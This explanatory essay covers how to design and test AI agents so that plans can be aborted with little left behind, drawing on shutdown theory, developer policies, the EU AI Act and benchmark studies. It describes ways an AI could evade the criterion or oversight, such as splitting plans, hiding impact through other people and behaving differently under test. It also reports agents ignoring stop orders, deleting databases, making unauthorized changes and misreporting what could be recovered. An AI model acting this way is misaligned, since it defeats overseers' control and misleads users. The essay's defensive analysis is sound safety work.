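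Shavit and colleagues expect fallbacks to become harder to maintain as agents' plans grow more complex, and they think some may need a second agent to carry them out. That agent would need an off-switch too, and its actions should count towards $k$. Shavit and colleagues also ask whether users should approve an action only if it comes with a fallback. Such a rule would be close to the criterion, but it would also need a standard for how good the fallback has to be.

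A fallback that works for one abort may fail when many happen at once. The paper describes a company whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle those cases. If the company receives 10,000 applications a day, the staff handle about 100. A fault that stops every chatbot for a day would leave them with 100 days of work. So if many copies of an AI rely on the same people or the same cancellation service, developers should check whether the criterion could still be met if one order stopped them all.

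### What theory assumes about the world after shutdown

Theoretical work on shutdown also needs some assumption about what the agent leaves behind. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make that assumption explicit. An agent first acts in a way that may influence a person, the person decides whether to ask for shutdown, and the agent then decides whether to obey. The variable $S$ is 0 if the agent and all its subagents have shut down, and $U$ is how good the result is for the person. The paper calls an agent *cautious* if

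$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0,$$

meaning that shutting it down would, on average, leave the person no worse off than some neutral level.

Without a requirement to be cautious, an agent could obey every order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a sensible person won't switch off something they can't do without. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent benefits the person, or at least does no harm on average, if it is cautious, obeys, and ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever shutdown would be better.

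This is the closest the theory comes to an abortable plan, but it measures value, whereas the criterion measures change. An AI that has cured 40 of 100 patients can be cautious even though it has changed a great deal. Designers can also choose the neutral level. For the trip, they could set it at a loss of $100, which would make it resemble the limit $\varepsilon$.

A more serious difference is that caution depends on the average outcome. Suppose the order is equally likely to come when shutdown would leave the owner $200 better off as when it would leave them $150 worse off. The average is a gain of $25, so the agent is cautious, but half of all aborts break a $100 limit on losses. Carey and Everitt note that one can treat each moment of a longer task as a separate shutdown problem. Requiring caution at every moment would remove much of the difference.

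They also compare two ways of designing an agent's goals, which differ in whether the agent prepares for the order. *Utility indifference* gives the agent compensating utility if the order comes, so that it gains nothing by preventing the order, but the agent then plans as if the order will never come. *Causal indifference* makes the agent choose a plan that does well whether or not the order comes, while ignoring its own influence on whether it comes.

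Suppose a refundable room costs $200 and a non-refundable one $180. An agent with utility indifference takes the cheaper room. An agent with causal indifference adds the cost if the trip goes ahead to the cost if it is cancelled. The non-refundable room costs $180 either way, for a total of $360, while the refundable room costs $200 if the trip goes ahead and nothing if it is cancelled. The agent books the refundable room and has no reason to talk the owner out of cancelling. But equal weights exaggerate how often people cancel. The agent would pay up to $360 for a refundable room even if only one trip in a hundred fell through, so designers would need to choose the weights carefully.

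*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) makes stronger assumptions about the state after shutdown. Its agent ranks deference to people first, low impact fourth and the task last. In the paper's model of longer tasks, switching the agent off moves the whole game into a shutdown state that it never leaves, and each later round adds a fixed amount to the score. This model leaves out the harm from paint machines that go on copying themselves, unless that harm is already included in the fixed amount. The paper also has a model in which the rest of the world keeps changing after the agent is off, but that game lasts only one round.

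Nayebi assumes the caution condition and applies it to the starting state, before the agent has acted, when shutdown is usually harmless. The hard case is an abort order that comes halfway through a plan, when the agent has had time to make shutdown harmful. Nayebi offers an optional penalty for late shutdown, but it depends on how much control people have lost, not on what the agent has left behind. He does cover one kind of leftover by requiring any agent that his agent creates to inherit the same five goals, including deference.

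One of his proofs supports using a finite horizon. No procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility, but a computer can check this over a fixed number of steps in a reasonable time. A criterion that required a low residue forever would face the same kind of problem.

Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. For the electricity network, that means having an operator ready to take over, so the abort subplan depends on people as well as software.

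### What developers and the law ask for

AI companies already give their models rules for such situations, but mostly leave the models to apply them with judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models and plays a large part in their training. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm during a task, even if somebody asks for them. It also considers it a fault to ask needless questions during simple tasks. It would rather Claude raised doubts before starting a task than abandoned it partway, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting.

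Raising doubts early is sound advice for an AI that has doubts of its own, but it doesn't help an owner who changes their mind partway through the work. Because a person can order an abort at any point, the AI should also, under the criterion, arrange the work so that stopping partway does little harm.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes, along with expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. The company revised the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do, not side effects.

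Controlling side effects during a task should make an abort easier, but a plan can have no side effects and still be hard to abandon. The owner asked for the concert tickets, so the $300 payment isn't a side effect. It becomes a loss only when the owner no longer wants the trip.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the idea of an abort subplan. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require, where appropriate and proportionate, that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This requires more than cutting the power, since a driverless car that stops dead on a motorway is not in a safe state.

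The Act doesn't define "safe state", and the term describes the system rather than everything it has changed. A factory robot that lowers its load and locks its arm would presumably be in a safe state, even if it had already drilled holes in the wrong place. Article 14 is also a design requirement, so someone has to prepare the safe state before the system goes into use. To turn "safe state" into a criterion for an abortable plan, a regulator or standards body would have to add quantities, most importantly how much damage may remain and how long people must keep checking for it.

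### How an AI could get around the criterion

An AI that finds the criterion inconvenient could exploit almost every quantity in it. The easiest to exploit is $k$, because an AI can use a single action to start a program that takes 10,000 more, or to hire a company to clean up for a month. The count therefore has to include every action the subplan sets off, and developers still need a rule for what counts as one action.

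An AI can also get around the limit by splitting a plan. If it treats the purchase of four $75 tickets as four separate plans, each leaves a residue of $75 and passes. The limit should apply to the total residue from everything the AI does under one order from a person. A further limit on each month's total would cover the case where an owner innocently gives four small orders.

A subtler way is for an AI to prepare everything reversibly, then take every irreversible step in the same second. People could abort the plan almost perfectly until that second, but there would be nothing left to abort afterwards. This takes the advice to leave the tickets until last to an extreme. Delaying a point of no return helps only if people know it is coming and have time to object, so the AI should have to give notice. An hour's notice might be enough before buying the concert tickets, but not before selling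 a house.

An agent could also get around the criterion by acting through other people. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent barred from an action could email somebody and persuade them to take it, while hiding the impact from the user. The initial inaction baseline counts that person's action, but this helps only if whoever calculates the residue knows about the email.

The AI also supplies most of the estimates. It can report that a flight is cancellable when it isn't under the small print, or assume that a supplier will take back 40 tins of paint. Even an honest AI that considers 20 plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted residue will tend to choose a plan whose residue it has underestimated. Somebody other than the AI should confirm the terms of the largest cancellations before the step that depends on them.

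### What abortability costs

Flexibility usually costs money. Suppose the concert hall sells refundable tickets for $60 more. If people call off one trip in 20, the refund saves an average of $15 per trip, so the owner loses an average of $45 by buying refundable tickets. They save money on average only if people call off more than one trip in five. Yet with a limit of $100 and no approval, the criterion requires refundable tickets no matter how unlikely an abort is.

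That is a poor bargain for concert tickets, and the owner should approve the cheaper ones. The extra cost makes more sense when the loss would fall on someone who never agreed to the risk, or when an abort is most likely precisely when the plan is going badly wrong.

Waiting is also risky. If there is a 10% chance that the concert will sell out before Wednesday, leaving the tickets until last could spoil the trip. The AI would do better to ask on Monday whether it may buy them straight away, though the owner has to be there to answer.

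The experiments in *Leave no Trace* suggest that the effect of caution on performance varies a great deal from task to task. Caution helped the robot on the cliff. But giving the robot with the puck four attempts at each reset instead of one lowered its reward by up to a quarter, while cutting its hard resets by a further factor of 2.5. An office assistant may lose almost no performance by keeping drafts and backups, while an assistant that trades shares could hardly work at all if it had to be able to reverse every trade.

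Competition makes even small expenses and delays matter. Shavit and colleagues expect companies to feel pressure to adopt agents before checking them properly, because an agent can succeed on average and still fail in rare, important cases. Aborts are such cases. A company that drops the refundable bookings and waiting periods will look faster and cheaper until it has to abort a plan.

Some jobs can't be planned so that they can be aborted at every point, however much money or time is spent. A demolition crew can stop at any time while it surveys a tower, clears the street and places the charges, and it can take the charges out again. Once the charges go off, no subplan can keep the further impact low. Raising the limit enough to allow the explosion would make it useless for everything else the crew does that week. The crew should keep the ordinary limit until the explosion, which should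 require explicit permission.

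## Testing whether an aborted run meets the criterion

The criterion applies to every moment at which somebody might call off a plan, so one successful abort proves little. When a plan runs entirely on computers, testers can copy the environment, run the plan in one copy, abort it, and compare the result with a second copy in which the agent never began. The second copy is a real initial inaction baseline, which people can only estimate outside a test.

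### Running matched copies

Suppose a company wants an AI to reorganize its shared drive and email the staff whose folders move. Before using the AI, the company could test aborts as follows:

1. List everything the plan could touch, including files, passwords, scheduled jobs, outgoing messages, other agents and the AI's own memory. Someone other than the AI should check the list.
2. Make identical copies of the environment from one snapshot, with the same simulated staff working in each. In one copy, the AI begins the job. In at least two others, the manager withdraws the order just before the first step.
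3. Choose the moment of the abort at random, allowing for moments in the middle of a step, and don't tell the AI when it will come.
4. Order the abort and count the AI's further actions. At the same moment, make another copy in which the AI does nothing more, to show what would have happened without the clean-up.
5. Let every copy run until the horizon, then compare their final states and the records of everything they sent out.
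6. Trace each remaining difference to the plan, the clean-up or chance. Weigh the differences that the plan and the clean-up caused, and check the totals against the limits.

The test can only find differences in the items on its list. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent recorded a version of its files in Git during an unfinished merge of two earlier versions. The documented undo command restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was under way. Waghmare and Sufi noticed because those markers were on their list. They did not check some of Git's internal history, so "exact" restoration in their results means exact for the items they checked.

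Because the simulated staff also work in the never-started copies, the comparison shows whether the clean-up erased anything they did during the test.

The records of outgoing messages are needed because final states can match even when the AI has affected something outside the system. For example, an AI could email a customer and then delete the message from its sent folder. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) checks both the final state and a log of calls to outside services. It also runs each test twice with the same random seed, once with a fault and once without.

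*PartHackBench* (2026) starts each replay from a frozen snapshot, logs every successful change, and requires the values in two states to match exactly. This is practical because its environment has no network, no simultaneous users and no random failures. A company's shared drive has all three, so two copies of it will differ even if the AI never starts in either.

### From 412 differences to 12

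Suppose 412 files differ between the aborted run and a never-started run. Many of these differences may have nothing to do with the AI, because programs write the time into logs and give temporary files random names. If 400 of the 412 also differ between two never-started runs, then

$$412 - 400 = 12$$

files remain to be explained. The 400 have to be among the original 412. If 400 files differ between the never-started runs but only 390 of them are in the first list, 22 remain.

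Subtracting the files that vary anyway would miss any trace of the plan in them, such as a password the AI wrote into a log that varies because it records the time. The company should therefore also remove known sources of variation, like times, from the 400 files and compare what is left.

It also assumes that two never-started runs show all the ordinary variation. Suppose a program refreshes a file in 10% of runs, whatever the AI does. The file will look the same in two never-started runs 82% of the time, so it could easily end up among the 12. With 20 never-started runs, the chance that it looks the same in all of them falls to about 12%.

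The count of 12 files does not measure the residue. Eleven might hold settings for empty folders and the twelfth a working password, or all 12 might be records for overseers, which the criterion exempts.

The same method works for an agent's behaviour. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports that repeated runs of an unchanged agent agreed with one another at 0.950 to 0.975, where 1 is perfect agreement. An agent restored from a saved copy matched the original to within one task in 20. When the researchers hid the old instructions and had an optimizer write an undo, the result fell short of the saved copy by about 0.16. They needed the repeated runs to tell how much of that gap was due to chance.

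### What 60 successful aborts show

Suppose the company orders 60 aborts at random steps and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

If all 60 tests pass, a common shortcut estimates the upper bound on the chance of failure as 3 divided by the number of tests, or 5%. So 60 passes are enough if people accept a 5% chance of failure, but a 1% chance would require about 300 passes. A single failure among the 60 tests would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

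This calculation assumes that the comparison catches every failure and that the company decided on 60 tests in advance. A company that restarts the count after each failure, without changing anything, will eventually get 60 passes in a row from almost any AI.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the company runs 12 different jobs five times each, and whether an abort works depends entirely on the job. It then has only 12 independent results, and the upper bound for other jobs of the same kind is about 22%. Sah and colleagues note the same limitation in their main tests, which included thousands of runs but only 12 workflows.

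Finally, the bound applies to the failure rate averaged over the steps at which the company orders aborts. If a plan has 100 equally likely steps and an abort always fails at one of them, the failure rate is 1%, and 60 random aborts will miss that step about 55% of the time. The plan still fails the criterion, which covers every step. People also don't order aborts at random, and the dangerous step may be the one that prompts them to abort. The company should therefore also test aborts deliberately before, during and after every step that changes something important.

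Sah and colleagues found that recovery rates differed widely between those moments. They interrupted Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with faults instead of abort orders, and the agents had to finish the job rather than undo it. The table gives the rates on four workflows, counting only trials in which the agent succeeded in the matching fault-free run.

| When the fault occurred | Agent simply tried again | Agent checked the outcome first |
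|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change but before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Faults partway through a step left behind a lock file that blocked Git, a half-created database table, and an unfinished upload that the agent's check couldn't detect. Retrying duplicated an effect in 82.5% of these trials. Checking before retrying helped only in the cloud workflow, where the agent could see that a new service already existed and continue from there. The check was a later addition to the study, so its results are more tentative, but they suggest that a test that orders aborts only between completed steps will miss the worst cases.

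### What happens when people interrupt agents

Some agents don't stop when told to. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents check a server's health and ordered them to halt after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, didn't stop in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job.

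The agents never mentioned the order in 20 trials when it appeared at the end of a command's output. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials with the same set-up, so the failure isn't common to all models.

Munirathinam also tested software outside the model that ended the run as soon as it detected the order. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, while asking the agents to cooperate worked in 23% of trials on the same task. This is good evidence for enforcing a stop from outside, but something else then has to do the clean-up. The health check only read information, so the experiment couldn't show how much a halted agent leaves behind.

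Withdrawing one request among several is closer to an abort. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five commercial voice agents five requests each and withdrew one while the tools were still running. GPT Live 1.0 handled the withdrawal correctly in 40% of its 20 cases, and the other four agents did so in 85% to 95% of theirs. An agent passed if it didn't announce the withdrawn request's result, so it could pass even if it let the unwanted job finish.

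Withdrawing one request also seemed to disrupt work on the others. On average, the agents reported all the results people still wanted 74% of the time, compared with 80% when nobody changed anything. A test of aborting one task should therefore also check the tasks that were supposed to continue.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on web tasks in which users added, corrected or withdrew details about 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, eventually succeeded in about 55% of tasks after an addition and just over half after a correction. In one failed run, the user changed the starting point while the agent was comparing walking and driving times, but the old starting point stayed in the form and the agent gave the wrong answer. The study scored whether agents met the user's final request, and users never cancelled a whole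 task.

*Nexus* (2026) does count effects after a cancellation. It tests the software that carries out agents' tasks. Each task had 12 stages, and each stage added a record. The researchers cancelled every task after three records. Programs that checked for a cancellation before each stage added nothing more. Programs without the check completed all 12 stages, adding eight or nine records after the system had confirmed the cancellation. The system still listed those tasks as cancelled.

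This comes close to measuring further impact, though the net reading would also count the first three records.

A run can stop correctly and still skip its clean-up. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that connects a model to its tools, describes an engine that stops correctly but then crashes on exit and skips its end-of-session scripts. An abort subplan in one of those scripts would never run, but the engine would still pass a test that checked only whether new actions had stopped.

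Research on undoing code changes gives some idea of what a residue might look like. In *Skill Issue* (2026), a language model reversed old software changes to create tasks for coding agents. A check rejected 56 of 280 results because the model had either removed something the remaining code needed or deleted a function's only use but left the function. Of those 56, 36 had already passed an automated test. The model was undoing other people's old work, which may be harder than undoing its own recent work.

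Agents leave unnecessary changes even when they finish a job. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) classed about 18% of the pieces of code in successful patches (2,717 of 15,191) as unneeded. The researchers wrote instructions telling agents to reverse each failed experiment before trying the next, but never tested them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal, the agent also made changes the user hadn't authorized. An aborted run can't be judged by whether it achieved its goal, so a test has to look directly for unneeded or unauthorized changes.

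Few studies measure what an aborted task leaves behind, rather than whether the agent stopped or finished a revised task. Waghmare and Sufi measured what remained after an undo, but their test software, not an interrupted agent, performed the undo. None of these studies tests a language-model agent by ordering it to wind up a whole job at random moments and comparing the result with a run in which the agent never started the job.

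Part of the reason is that many test environments provide no way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. In the environment of *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), no operation restores an earlier state. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which tests agents that edit office documents, lists as a possible future test removing one approved change while keeping another.

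### When agents misreport what can be undone

An agent's answer about whether an abort worked can be wrong. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work. According to Lemkin's account in LatestLY, it also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He recovered the data anyway. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes rollbacks as covering database changes.

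Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In either case, if he had believed the agent, a reversible loss would have become permanent.

Agents can also be wrong about how far an action reaches. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's later statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. If an agent like this had written the list of what its plan could touch, it would have left out the live database. The agent also called the deletion irreversible, but the Replit case shows why somebody should check such a claim with the company that stores the data.

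Whether an action is reversible can depend on details that an agent may not know. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into simple web forms, closed the tab without saving, and reopened it. The text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. An agent that relies on reopening a tab to restore text could therefore lose it, depending on the browser and the editor.

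The company can test the AI's reports along with its aborts. After each abort and before the comparison, the AI should state what it has reversed, what remains and what people could still recover. Suppose it claims a complete reversal in 50 of 60 aborts, and the comparison finds leftovers in five of those 50. Then 10% of those claims are false, even if every leftover is small enough to meet the criterion. The company should also try to recover whatever the AI says can't be recovered.

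### What the tests can't show

A matched copy reproduces only part of the world, and a real plan may have effects beyond that part. Sah and colleagues used simulated versions of payment and cloud services, and He and colleagues used simulated tools. A simulated mail server can record that the AI sent a message, but no customer reads it. Connecting the copies to real services creates a different problem, because the copies can then affect one another. If the aborted run books the last room in a real hotel, the room is also gone for the never-started run, and the comparison shows no difference.

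The tests also provide little information about effects after the horizon. In a simulated environment, the company can move the clock forward a month to see whether a forgotten job starts on Friday or a password expires, but this only works for processes the simulation includes. It won't reveal that a supplier kept a copy of a confidential file and will use it next year.

People's reactions are harder still to copy. The simulated users in He and colleagues' study delivered their interruptions as intended in 699 of 700 conversations, but that doesn't show that they react like real users. A customer whose invitation is cancelled might ignore the change, complain or take their business elsewhere. Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the aborted plan. If the company has many small real jobs, it could choose at random which to begin and abort and which never to start, then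 compare the average outcomes. That comparison would still miss a serious reaction that happens only once in a thousand jobs.

The AI may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Invented customer names, a drive with no history or an abort order on every job could reveal that a job is a test. Suppose an AI fails 20% of aborts when it believes the job is real, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests out of ten. It will fail only 2% of the tests, so it has about a 30% chance of passing 60 in a row. The 5% bound would then not extend from the tests to real jobs.

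It would help to make the copies more realistic and to occasionally abort real jobs where little can go wrong. Real jobs have no matched copy, so the company can check only for obvious leftovers, such as passwords that still work, helpers that are still running and corrections that were never sent. If those turn up more often after real aborts than after tests, the company shouldn't rely on the test results. Even if they don't, the AI may still be treating small jobs differently from large ones, which are too risky to abort as an experiment.
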